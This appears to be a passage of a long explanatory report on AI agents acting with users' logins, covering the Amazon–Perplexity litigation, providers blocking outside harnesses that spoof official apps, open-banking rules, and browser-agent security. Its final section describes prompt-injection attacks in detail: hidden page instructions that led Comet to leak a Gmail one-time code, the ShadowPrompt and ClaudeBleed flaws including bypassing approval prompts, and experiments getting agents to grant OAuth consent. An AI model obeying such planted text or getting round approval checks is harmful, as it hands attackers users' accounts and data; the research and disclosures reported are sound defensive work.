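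On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reported that Amazon also called Comet's tool "uniquely reckless" in its petition. The court rejected the request on 10 September.

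Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that something Perplexity told the judges was inconsistent with what its own servers did. An error about the servers could matter a great deal, since the court relied on the finding that they didn't communicate with Amazon's.

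Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which customers had agreed. The message fits the court's footnote well, because Amazon was telling customers that the rule binds them.

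Amazon's objections to Muse resembled those it had made to Comet. It said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords went into secure storage, where the assistant could use them without seeing them. That may protect a password from the language model, but a court would also want to know whose computer used the stored login to contact Amazon, which was the question that mattered in Comet's case.

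The case went back to San Francisco, where Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Such a claim could avoid the main obstacle in the August ruling. If Perplexity's employees tested the Assistant on Amazon, they were the users, and a company is normally responsible for what its employees do at work.

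On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but allowed its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This may be because Amazon alleges that Perplexity's servers do more of the work when the Assistant runs on those devices. If so, who accessed Amazon might depend on whether a customer used her laptop or her phone, even if she asked the same agent for the same coffee.

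## Subscription logins reused by outside agents, and what terms of service can do

Amazon relied on its contract with customers when it told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use. In 2026, Anthropic and Google enforced the same kind of contract against subscribers who ran outside agents on their personal AI plans. Anthropic mostly blocked the programs, while Google suspended accounts. The subscribers had paid and were using their own logins, and some learned of the rule only when they lost access.

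### A token issued to one program and used by another

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models in two main ways. Developers can use the official API with a key and pay by the amount of text the model processes. Individuals can pay a flat monthly price to use Claude in Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code. When a subscriber logs in to Claude Code, Anthropic issues the app an OAuth token, which the app sends with its requests.

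OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let subscribers use their Claude login in OpenCode instead of Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, it also sent headers (information attached to a request) that made Anthropic's server treat its requests as coming from Claude Code. OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, could also run on a subscriber's login.

An OAuth token normally identifies the program calling the service, as in the printing service example. Here the provider had issued the token to its own app, and a different program presented it under that app's name. The provider can't easily check the name, because an app on the user's computer can't reliably hide a secret from the computer's owner. Limiting the token's scope doesn't help either, since both programs do the same thing: send text to a model and get text back.

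As with a borrowed cookie, software that the service hasn't approved is therefore using a valid credential that belongs to the right user. The terms of service didn't allow this use, but the other three permissions were in place: the subscriber had asked for the work, her plan included use of the model, and the server accepted the requests until the provider tightened its checks.

### What Anthropic blocked

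PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 9 January that OpenCode and other outside apps had stopped connecting to Claude subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic had tightened its "safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". A harness is the program that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. He said unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company was reversing those bans.

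By April, Anthropic was giving a different reason. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that the company emailed subscribers to say their plans would no longer cover outside harnesses, including OpenClaw, from 4 April because these put "an outsized strain on our systems". Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for the extra usage (The Next Web, 2026), so the change was closer to a price rise than a ban.

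In *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic said in a notice dated 15 June that it had paused a planned change to how subscriptions cover its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. It added that "third-party app usage" still counted against subscription limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April email. Anthropic may have meant apps that use its toolkit under the subscriber's own login, but it didn't specify.

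Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* limits subscription logins to ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Developers may not offer that login in their own products, send requests through their users' plans, or collect and store users' session tokens. They should use an API key instead. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

Anthropic does let a platform run Claude Code for its users, provided the program is unmodified and each user signs in to it directly. The platform then never handles the token, and Anthropic's program makes the requests. A developer on Google's forum asked for the same arrangement in *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*. His tool would start Google's official program, pass it instructions and read the output, without touching the login. Other users had answered him, but he wanted an official reply he could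 rely on.

### What Google suspended

In February 2026, people who had connected OpenClaw to their logins for Antigravity, Google's coding application, began losing access. Some were paying $250 a month, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity, wrote that Google had seen "a massive increase in malicious usage" that had badly degraded the service for others. In the same post, quoted by VentureBeat, he conceded that some of the users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. He wrote that Google would give them a way back, but that it had limited capacity and wanted to be fair to its "actual users", though some of those who lost access were paying $250 a month.

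One affected subscriber, Wilson0910, wrote in *Antigravity service disabled* that he had thought he was just reaching the service through another interface. Google replied that it was rolling out an automated unban for all affected accounts. It kept the rule but promised clearer steps for getting an account back. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, another subscriber posted a reply from Google's support staff. After three weeks and an investigation, they confirmed his suspension and refused to restore his access.

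Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* now gives using OpenClaw with a Gemini CLI login as an example of a violation that may lead to suspension or termination of the account. It is less clear when subscribers could first read this. In the discussion *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*, a commenter who remembered searching for such a rule said Google had added it only two days earlier, and linked to the change. The comment was about Gemini CLI, and Antigravity has its own terms.

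### A contract with the account holder

Terms of service are a contract in which the company provides access and the account holder promises to follow the rules. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes itself as "a contract between you and Anthropic", and Google calls the Antigravity agreement binding. The promise generally binds the account holder only if she had a fair chance to see the terms and did something that showed agreement. Ticking a box is good evidence of agreement, and continuing to browse a site with a link to its terms at the bottom of the page is much weaker evidence.

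Terms of service most clearly bind the account holder, who agreed to them. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, and the developers of an outside program aren't parties to the subscriber's agreement, although they may have accepted terms themselves when they opened an account. In some circumstances, a company can also sue an outsider for inducing its customers to break their contracts.

Breaking a contract is usually not a crime, and the company doesn't normally have to prove that the customer meant to break it. A customer who didn't know what her agent was doing may have a good defence under the CFAA, but she has a much weaker one against a claim that she broke a promise not to use automated software.

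### What the usual clauses cover

Many terms of service restrict automated access. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using its services "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless the customer has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly allowed it. This version of the terms took effect in October 2025, three months before the OpenCode block. The clause covers automated clicking as well as direct API calls, so Anthropic's own browser agent would violate the terms of any website with a similar clause.

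A second common clause forbids sharing credentials. Anthropic's customers may not share their login information "with anyone else" or make their accounts available to others. Whether an agent breaks this rule probably depends on where it runs. A program on a customer's own laptop isn't obviously "anyone else", so agentcookie's transfer from one of the customer's Macs to another may be allowed. But a customer who gives a token to a company that runs an agent on its own servers has shared it with that company.

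The clause on reverse engineering is harder to apply. Anthropic forbids customers to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble, or otherwise reduce our Services to human-readable form", except where the law overrides the ban. The requests that Craft's agent studies are in the user's own browser, often in a format that a person can read without special work. A customer could argue that the agent reduced nothing to human-readable form because the requests were already readable. Anthropic could answer that working out how an undocumented interface behaves is reverse engineering in the ordinary sense. The customer's argument would be weaker if they had installed a skill called Private API Reversal.

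Google goes further and names an agent. Its Antigravity terms class the use of outside software to access the service as a breach, and give "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth" as the example. That is clear enough for OpenClaw users, but the preceding sentence also prohibits using Antigravity "in connection with products not provided by us". Read literally, that could include almost any tool a programmer has installed. In a forum thread called *WARNING*, a retired software engineer complained that there seemed to be no legal way to use the product. Google presumably doesn't mean that, but customers and their agents have to guess what it does mean.

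### hiQ v. LinkedIn

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* is the case usually cited to show the gap between hacking law and contract law. hiQ collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in, and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access.

In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favour, reasoning that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably didn't apply to pages open to everyone. But in November the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping the site, and that its contractors had breached it by using fake accounts. The court left some of hiQ's defences for trial, including its argument that LinkedIn had known about the scraping and tolerated it for too long. The companies settled in December, with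 a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent order to stop scraping.

hiQ thus made its best argument on the hacking claim and still lost its access to the data. An agent's user may be in a weaker position than hiQ was, because she is usually logged in. The Ninth Circuit distinguished LinkedIn's public profiles from the password-protected accounts in *Power Ventures*, so *hiQ* offers her little help under the CFAA. On the contract, there is seldom any doubt that she has an agreement with the site, since she opened an account there.

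### Who bears the result when the agent chose the method

A company that finds a breach of its terms can refuse the requests, suspend or close the account, or sue. Suing an individual is rarely worthwhile. Damages normally compensate the company for what it lost, and Ines's library lost nothing when her agent renewed a book. An AI provider could claim the difference between the subscription price and what the same usage would have cost through its API. One developer on X called Anthropic's January block "the gentlest it could've been", because Anthropic could have closed accounts or charged people the difference retroactively.

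Suspending an account is cheaper for the company than going to court, but it can harm the customer far more than the breach harmed the company. In *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, a user reported that connecting OpenClaw to one Google tool had led to him losing access to both Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and that OpenClaw hadn't warned him.

Other users had reasons to think they had permission. *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage* is by a user who had seen a "Sign in with Google" option in OpenClaw and assumed that Google supported the connection. That was a natural mistake, because millions of people use similar buttons to log in to services Google doesn't object to. A genuine login page shows that Google is checking the user's identity, but he took it to mean that Google approved of the program.

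The thread *WARNING* began with a user who said that Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, had told him to use an outside program called antigravity-claude-proxy, and that his account was banned the next day. We have only his word for this, and he could have checked the terms before following the advice. Still, it was reasonable to expect advice from Google's model to comply with Google's rules. If an agent had installed the program on its own mid-task, he might have first learned of it when he lost his account.

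Under the usual terms, the customer bears the loss in all these cases. Anthropic's consumer terms make her responsible for "all activity occurring under your Account", with no exception for activity initiated by software.

The agent provider's contract may also put responsibility on the user. Suppose Ines's agent is Claude, on a subscription in the United States. By giving it instructions, she promises Anthropic that she has all the permissions needed for its actions, arguably including the renewal of a novel she never mentioned. She also agrees to cover Anthropic's costs if the library sues it over the renewal. If Claude's choice of method lost her an account she needed for work, the terms cap what Anthropic would owe her at her last six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Local law can override parts of this. The European edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025)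 preserves the user's right to a service of satisfactory quality, though whether an agent that breaks a website's rules meets that standard would be a new question.

These terms put the risk on the person least able to foresee it. Ines may not know which method her agent is using, let alone whether the library allows it. The agent's maker could at least have the agent read a site's terms first.

### Who owns the unused part of a subscription

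Subscribers objected that they had paid for a certain amount of usage and that it shouldn't matter which program they used. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called Anthropic's block "very customer hostile". His complaint is strongest for light users, such as the man who clicked "Sign in with Google" to try his subscription in another program.

Providers have a good reason to restrict heavy users' reuse of subscription logins, because the same usage can cost far more at API prices. A commenter on Hacker News estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of the API, while the top subscription cost $200. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that the analyst's own assistant cost $25 to $50 a day after the April change, or $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month. A provider can sell that much for a flat fee only if most customers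 use far less than they could. Anthropic says its advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage".

But banning outside programs is a crude way to limit heavy use. Anthropic's own Claude Code can also run all night, while some people connect OpenClaw just to sort their email once a day. Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone, which would have treated all programs equally but annoyed many more customers.

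The providers' other reasons don't depend on the amount of usage. If several programs identify themselves as Claude Code, Anthropic finds it harder to tell a thief with a stolen token from a subscriber with unusual software, and the mistaken bans in January suggest its filters already had trouble doing this. Support staff can do little about a fault in a program their company didn't write, although the customer may well blame the model.

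OpenAI made the opposite choice. Soon after the January block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that he was working with the company so that subscribers to Codex, its coding agent, could use their plans inside OpenCode. OpenAI had an obvious interest in attracting a rival's unhappy customers, but its decision suggests that a provider can tolerate outside programs on a flat-rate plan if it agrees to them in advance, at least while it is willing to bear the cost.

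In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. A subscriber can now give an outside agent an official API key instead of the login that Anthropic issued to Claude Code, and use the credits to pay for some of the agent's work.

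## Bank data services that moved from borrowed logins to official interfaces

Banking began replacing borrowed logins with official access years earlier, and on a much larger scale. For roughly two decades, companies called data aggregators have collected people's financial records from their banks and passed them to budgeting, lending and payment apps. JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Data Aggregation* describes two methods. An aggregator can connect through an official API, or it can use screen scraping, in which its software logs in with the customer's username and password and copies what the bank's website displays. Instead of copying pages, some aggregators called the private endpoints behind a bank's website or mobile app.

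### Why customers shared their passwords and why banks objected

A budgeting app could show someone a current account at one bank, a credit card at another and a mortgage at a third only if it could access all three. Payment apps needed to check that a new user owned the account she wanted to pay from. They could send two tiny deposits and ask her a few days later how much had arrived, or an aggregator could log in as her and confirm ownership in seconds. By 2024, more than 100 million people in the United States had let an outside service access their financial data, according to an estimate in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on such access.

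Banks disliked the arrangement partly for the same reasons that led to OAuth. One break-in at an aggregator could expose logins for thousands of banks, and an app that needed only a balance could usually send money as well. Banks also couldn't tell whether a customer login, perhaps from a data centre at three in the morning, came from a budgeting app or a thief. *CBA Comment on CFPB SBREFA Outline for Rulemaking* (2024), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for retail banks, added that customers often think deleting an app withdraws their consent, although the company behind it can continue to collect their data.

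Nobody was sure who should pay if money disappeared. US law makes banks refund most unauthorised transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made the transfer and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. A bank could argue that she had authorised the aggregator, and she could answer that she had authorised it only to read her balance. If a thief had stolen the password from the aggregator, the bank might have to refund her and then try to recover the money from the aggregator, with which it had no contract.

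Banks also had a commercial reason to object, since an app that shows a customer all her accounts can also show her a rival's better savings rate. In Germany, banks' standard terms barred customers from entering their login codes on outside payment sites. The country's competition authority ruled in 2016 that those terms broke competition law, so the banks couldn't prevent the practice by contract alone.

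### What Plaid's users had agreed to

Plaid is an aggregator that connects bank accounts to apps such as the payment app Venmo. Its users typed in their own passwords because they wanted the connection, but several later sued, alleging that Plaid had used their logins to collect and sell far more information than the apps needed. They said its login screens resembled the banks' own. According to Proskauer's *Settlement in Plaid Fintech Data Case*, they also complained that nobody had conspicuously told them that Plaid received and kept access to their login details. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

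In 2021 the court dismissed the claim under the CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon later used against Perplexity, but let claims under state privacy law continue. Plaid agreed that summer to pay $58 million. American Banker's *Plaid settles class-action lawsuit for $58 million* gives an estimate of 98 million people affected, which comes to about 59 cents each. JURIST's *Plaid agrees to pay $58M in data privacy class action lawsuit* (2021) reports that the lawyers could ask for up to a quarter of the fund, which would leave about 44 cents each. Lieff Cabraser's *Final Approval Granted to $58 Million Settlement in Plaid Consumer Privacy Lawsuit* (2022), an announcement from the users' lawyers, reports that Judge Donna Ryu gave final approval on 20 July 2022.

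The settlement's other terms probably mattered more to users than the money. Plaid could store only data "necessary for Plaid to offer its services", unless the user expressly agreed to more. It had to delete transaction records of people who, as far as it could reasonably determine, had never connected an account to an app. Privacy World's *Financial Technology Company Reaches $58 Million Settlement to Resolve Data Privacy Litigations* (2021) adds that Plaid had to tell users how to manage their connections and delete their stored data.

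Those terms address Plaid's alleged use of logins for things users hadn't asked for, but not the banks' complaints. The settlement didn't ban the use of customers' passwords, require Plaid to identify itself to banks, or specify who would pay for a theft.

### The European rules

The European Union had already dealt with most of this in its second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018. The directive gives customers the right to use outside services with their online payment accounts. Banks must give those services access, even without a contract. Some only read account information, while others start payments. The accompanying technical standards, which have applied since September 2019, set out how banks and these services connect.

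If a customer in Dublin wants a budgeting app to read her account, the company behind the app must first register with a national financial regulator. It then obtains a digital certificate containing its name, registration number and the kinds of service it may offer, and presents this certificate to the bank when it connects. The customer tells the app what she agrees to share, and the bank asks her to prove who she is, usually on its own login page and with a second factor. The app can then read the accounts she chose, and can normally fetch new data up to four times a day when she isn't using it. She has to prove her identity to the bank again every 180 days (originally 90).

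The directive also requires a customer's bank to refund her, normally by the end of the next business day, if a payment service sends money without her authorisation. She doesn't have to work out which company's software failed first. If the payment service was at fault, it must compensate the bank, and it is up to the service to prove that its part of the process worked properly. Payment services need insurance or a similar guarantee for such claims, and so do services that only read data.

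A bank that didn't want competitors could obey such a law by building a slow interface that kept breaking. The technical standards therefore require the interface to perform as well as the bank's customer website or app. If five requests in a row get no answer within 30 seconds, the standards let a service presume that the interface is down and use the customer's ordinary online banking instead. The service must still identify itself to the bank, take only the data it needs, and keep a log that the regulator can inspect.

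The fallback is close to screen scraping, except that the bank knows which company is doing it. A regulator can exempt a bank from offering the fallback if its official interface has proved reliable. In 2023 the European Commission proposed dropping the general requirement to maintain a fallback, because doing so costs money and the official interfaces had improved.

### The American rule that nobody can enforce

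The United States took longer. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form, but leaves most of the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2017 the agency issued nine non-binding principles, according to ABA Banking Journal. One was that people shouldn't have to hand over their banking credentials to share their data. The agency finalised a binding rule in October 2024.

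According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets, along with some other financial companies. They must provide account terms, basic personal information and 24 months of transactions to the customer and to services she has authorised, through a developer interface (an official API). Under the CFPB's security requirements, a bank must not let a service use the customer's own login to access that interface. The service needs the customer's signed consent and may collect and use only what her request reasonably requires. It must ask for her consent again after a year, which would stop a service she had forgotten from collecting her data indefinitely.

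The rule discourages screen scraping but doesn't ban it outright. The Consumer Bankers Association (2024) had asked for an explicit ban on scraping any data a bank made available through its interface, including data the rule didn't cover. *Putting Privacy At The Centre* (Gowling WLG, 2026) reports that Canada plans to prohibit the practice. A ban is easier to justify where the official interface offers everything customers need. The American rule covers only credit cards and ordinary payment accounts, so a budgeting app might still have to scrape mortgage data.

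The American rule also settles less about liability than the European directive does. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* explains that the rule requires banks to share enough information for an outside service to start a payment, but leaves the consequences of that payment to existing law. The old dispute over what customers authorise when they connect an app could therefore continue even after outside services stop using their passwords.

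Banking groups and a Kentucky bank sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. After the change of administration, the agency stopped defending it. According to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, the CFPB asked the court in May 2025 to strike down the rule, but announced in July that it would rewrite it instead. On 29 October the court suspended the compliance deadlines, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. It also barred the agency from enforcing the rule, finding that the CFPB had probably exceeded its powers and acted arbitrarily.

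The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described the regulation as "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". In August the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without making it public (Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*). The rule's future was still unsettled after mid-October, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

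Who may request data on a customer's behalf is still unsettled. The statute defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual", using "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The 2024 rule treated any service that followed its consent procedure as a representative. The CFPB has since asked whether "representative" should cover only those with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. This limit could protect customers from a budgeting app that sells their data, but it could also exclude many services people use.

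### Who pays for the interface

The 2024 rule prohibits banks from charging customers or authorised services for the access it requires. The CFPB reasoned at the time that fees "would obstruct the data access right that Congress contemplated". Banks replied that section 1033 doesn't forbid reasonable charges and that a secure interface is expensive to run.

In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told aggregators that it intended to charge them for data it had been providing free. In September it and Plaid announced a new agreement under which Plaid would keep its access and pay for it, although they didn't publish the price. The rule that prohibited such fees was still officially in place at the time.

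Nowicki and Harper argue in *Trump Killed the CFPB's "Open Banking" Rule* that the fees are a way to crush competitors. An app can't get a JPMorgan customer's records from any other bank, and JPMorgan sells products that compete with the app. A large aggregator may be able to absorb a high fee or pass it on, but a small company may have to close. Nowicki and Harper also point out that JPMorgan had just opened a $3 billion headquarters, but this is a weaker argument because the price of a building doesn't show what it costs to answer a data request.

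Still, somebody has to pay for the interface. If access is free, an app has little reason to limit its requests, and the bank's other customers help cover the cost even if they never use an app. The CFPB has asked whether those customers should share the cost and whether it should cap any fees. Mondaq reports that the agency intends to end the total ban on fees. A cap based on what the service costs the bank would answer both sides' best arguments, but the CFPB would have to calculate that cost from figures mostly supplied by the banks. If the price is too high, some apps may go back to asking customers for their passwords.

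### What ordinary websites lack

AI agents have revived the dispute over borrowed logins. In October 2026, as National Law Review reports, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they would not let outside agents use customers' logins to act in their accounts. Wells Fargo allowed agents at the customer's own risk, under terms that treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's new terms similarly treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Federal law limits how far customers can sign away their right to a refund, so a court might not apply such clauses as written. JPMorgan and Citigroup still permit read-only access through official connections, so an agent can look up a balance but not pay a bill. Security is one reason for the restrictions, but agents could also move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to ones paying 3.3% to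 5%, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year.

European banks moved to official interfaces because the law required it, while American banks moved without an enforceable duty. Nowicki and Harper say some American banks did so because they expected regulation and because customers wanted the access. Contracts between a bank and an aggregator could do part of what the European directive does, by identifying the company that connects and dividing any losses. But negotiating such a contract takes bargaining power. Plaid could negotiate with JPMorgan because millions of people used both, whereas a new company with 500 users will probably have to buy its access through an aggregator such as Plaid.

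Most websites have no duty to negotiate and little reason to. No law makes Ines's library offer an official way to renew books. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, but that right would only get Ines her loan record, not a way to renew the atlas.

Identification would also be harder for the library than for a bank. A European certificate is useful because a regulator has checked the company behind it and can remove that company from the register. No regulator licenses software that renews library books, so even if a program could prove its identity, the library would have to decide for itself whether to trust its makers.

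Liability works best for losses that someone can repay. Banks already had to refund stolen money, so lawmakers mainly had to decide who would reimburse the bank. But an insurer can't give back the time a library patron loses when she waits three extra weeks for a novel, and the library has no procedure for compensating her.

Banks also have an easier technical job. A transaction at almost any bank has a date, an amount and a payee, so one standard format can serve thousands of banks. Library loans, gym waitlists and sick-leave records have little in common, so each site would need its own interface. Even the American rule exempts banks with less than $850 million in assets, and very few libraries or gyms come close to that size.

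## What an attacker gains when an agent holds a live session

A bank that lets agents use its customers' logins has to consider that someone other than the customer may be instructing the agent. An attacker may be able to do this by leaving a comment on a page the agent will read, without stealing a password or breaking into the bank.

Prompt injection works because a language model takes in everything as text. When a user asks a browser agent to summarise a page, the agent's software gives the model the request and the page's contents together, and the model has to distinguish instructions from other text. It can mistake a comment on the page for an instruction if the comment is written to look like part of the task. An attacker can hide the comment from the user by writing it in white text on a white background.

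Security engineers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that the person lacks. Norm Hardy coined the name in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its output, so someone with no right to touch the bills could overwrite them by giving the billing file's name.

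*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes browser agents as confused deputies. The user's session supplies the authority, the page supplies the target, and nothing checks that the two belong together. In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the deputy. Sites defend against that attack by checking that a request came from their own form, but a misled agent passes the check because it opens the real form and submits it.

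### How far one session reaches

An attacker who misleads an agent with a live session can usually make it do anything the account allows. Ines may ask her agent only to renew a library atlas, but injected text could make it read her loan history as well.

The damage can also spread to other accounts, because an agent in Ines's everyday browser can reach every site where she is logged in. Her email is probably the worst to lose, since other services send login codes and password resets there.

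Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Mind the Web* that what an attacker gains depends heavily on the agent's browser. They built a city-guide website, planted instructions in its comments and images, and gave four agents ordinary jobs such as summarising a page. Do Browser, an extension in the user's own browser, joined a video meeting with the camera on, exposed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in, and posted a confession of theft on Twitter. OpenAI's Operator ran in the cloud with only the logins its user had given it, and it usually asked before posting. It still posted an embarrassing comment when the user said she was going for coffee and wanted the task handled "end-to-end".

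Shapira and colleagues measured success rates on a third agent, Browser Use, running 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, though the researchers sometimes had to reword the planted text. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have long since replaced these two, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

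### Comet

In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed that an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. They hid instructions in the comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet's assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in her Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment, where anyone who saw them in time could use them to log in as her.

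The user had only clicked a button to summarise a page. The attacker never held her Gmail session. The same-origin policy didn't help, because the assistant read one site and then acted on another, as a person would.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After publishing their article on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed it.

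The next weakness involved instructions in a screenshot that people couldn't see but the assistant could read. According to *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), Brave reported it to Perplexity on 1 October, three weeks before publishing the article. Willison (2025) noted that the article didn't make clear whether Perplexity had fixed the weakness.

Perplexity was more dismissive of a third report. That October, the security company LayerX showed that instructions in a link could make Comet send out data from connected services. According to *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article about browser agents, Perplexity first classed the report as having no security impact. In November, another disclosure showed that a local interface in Comet gave access to the user's computer without their explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface after publication without announcing the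 change.

Amazon cited security concerns in its lawsuit over Comet, but these flaws mainly endangered Comet's users. An attacker who misuses a customer's account harms the shop only indirectly.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic has called its browser extension both Claude for Chrome and Claude in Chrome. Users can't run it while logged out, according to *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis by Zenity Labs, a company that sells security for AI agents.

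Before acting, the extension can ask the user to approve a plan that lists the steps and the sites it expects to visit. In a test by Zenity Labs, a user approved a plan to summarise a page, and the agent also went to Wikipedia, which wasn't in the plan. The detour did no harm, but it showed that the approved plan didn't confine the agent.

Koi Security found a more serious flaw and named it ShadowPrompt. The extension accepted instructions from any web address ending in claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA component, which also had a flaw. Together, the two flaws let any website the user visited send instructions to the agent without the user clicking anything. An attacker could, for example, steal a Gmail access token, read files in Google Drive and send email as the user, according to Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt*. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission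 prompts* reports that Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.0.41.

On 27 April 2026 LayerX reported that other browser extensions could take control of Claude too, even if they had no permissions. Anthropic's extension checked that a message came from a claude.ai page but didn't check whose code on that page had sent it. LayerX's researchers used this flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, to share a private Drive file with an outsider and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. They also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to a stranger and delete the sent message.

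Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the issue and had prepared a fix that removed the faulty message handler. But the version it released on 6 May kept the handler and added approval prompts instead. LayerX got past the prompts by starting the agent in the mode that acts without asking, which it could do without the user's consent. According to *Open Sesame!*, this took the researchers less than three hours.

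Another company, Manifold Security, reported a related bypass in May, and Anthropic closed the report as resolved. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that a patch had limited the tasks another extension could request without restricting which extensions could request them. In one of the tasks still available, Claude reads the user's Gmail inbox and clicks the unsubscribe links in promotional messages.

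On 7 July, Manifold found that the relevant code in version 1.0.80 was identical to the code it had first reported eight releases earlier. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked that version and confirmed the finding. By 14 July, Anthropic had published no response. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Anthropic had classed a second Manifold finding as informational on the grounds that only its own systems ever set the value in question.

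An attacker can use ClaudeBleed only if the victim has installed a malicious extension, so it threatens fewer people than ShadowPrompt did. LayerX reported no victims, and neither did Chaikin and Sahib. Malwarebytes advised users to turn off the mode that lets the agent act without asking, and to remove extensions they don't trust.

Better models would help with the first Comet flaw, in which the model treated text on a page as an instruction. They would not help with ClaudeBleed, because the extension's code delivered the attacker's message as though the user had sent it, which left the model little to detect. Manifold got the same result with every Opus, Sonnet and Fable model the extension offered.

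### Approving access that nobody asked for

OAuth relies on the user to approve an outside program's request for access. Hossen tested whether text on a page could get an agent to give that approval in the user's place.

He ran the test on his own server in June 2026, using agents built on the Browser Use framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In the first scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing records. According to a two-sentence note on the page, the work was blocked until someone cleared an "access review". The link led to a consent screen for giving an outside program access to the user's account.

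In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks. The page supplied a web address, which she hadn't chosen, to receive the account's future billing events.

The agents followed the instructions on the page in all 73 runs without a defence, 53 on the consent screen and 20 on the billing events. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, the agents took neither action in any of 92 runs. The consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", but this made no difference.

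Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that it shouldn't trust text on pages. The attack still succeeded in seven of ten runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which used the words "OAuth consent" and marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code, the same instruction reduced successes to one in ten. The margins of error are wide with ten runs, but the results suggest that a defence can look strong because the test pages make the attack easy to recognise.

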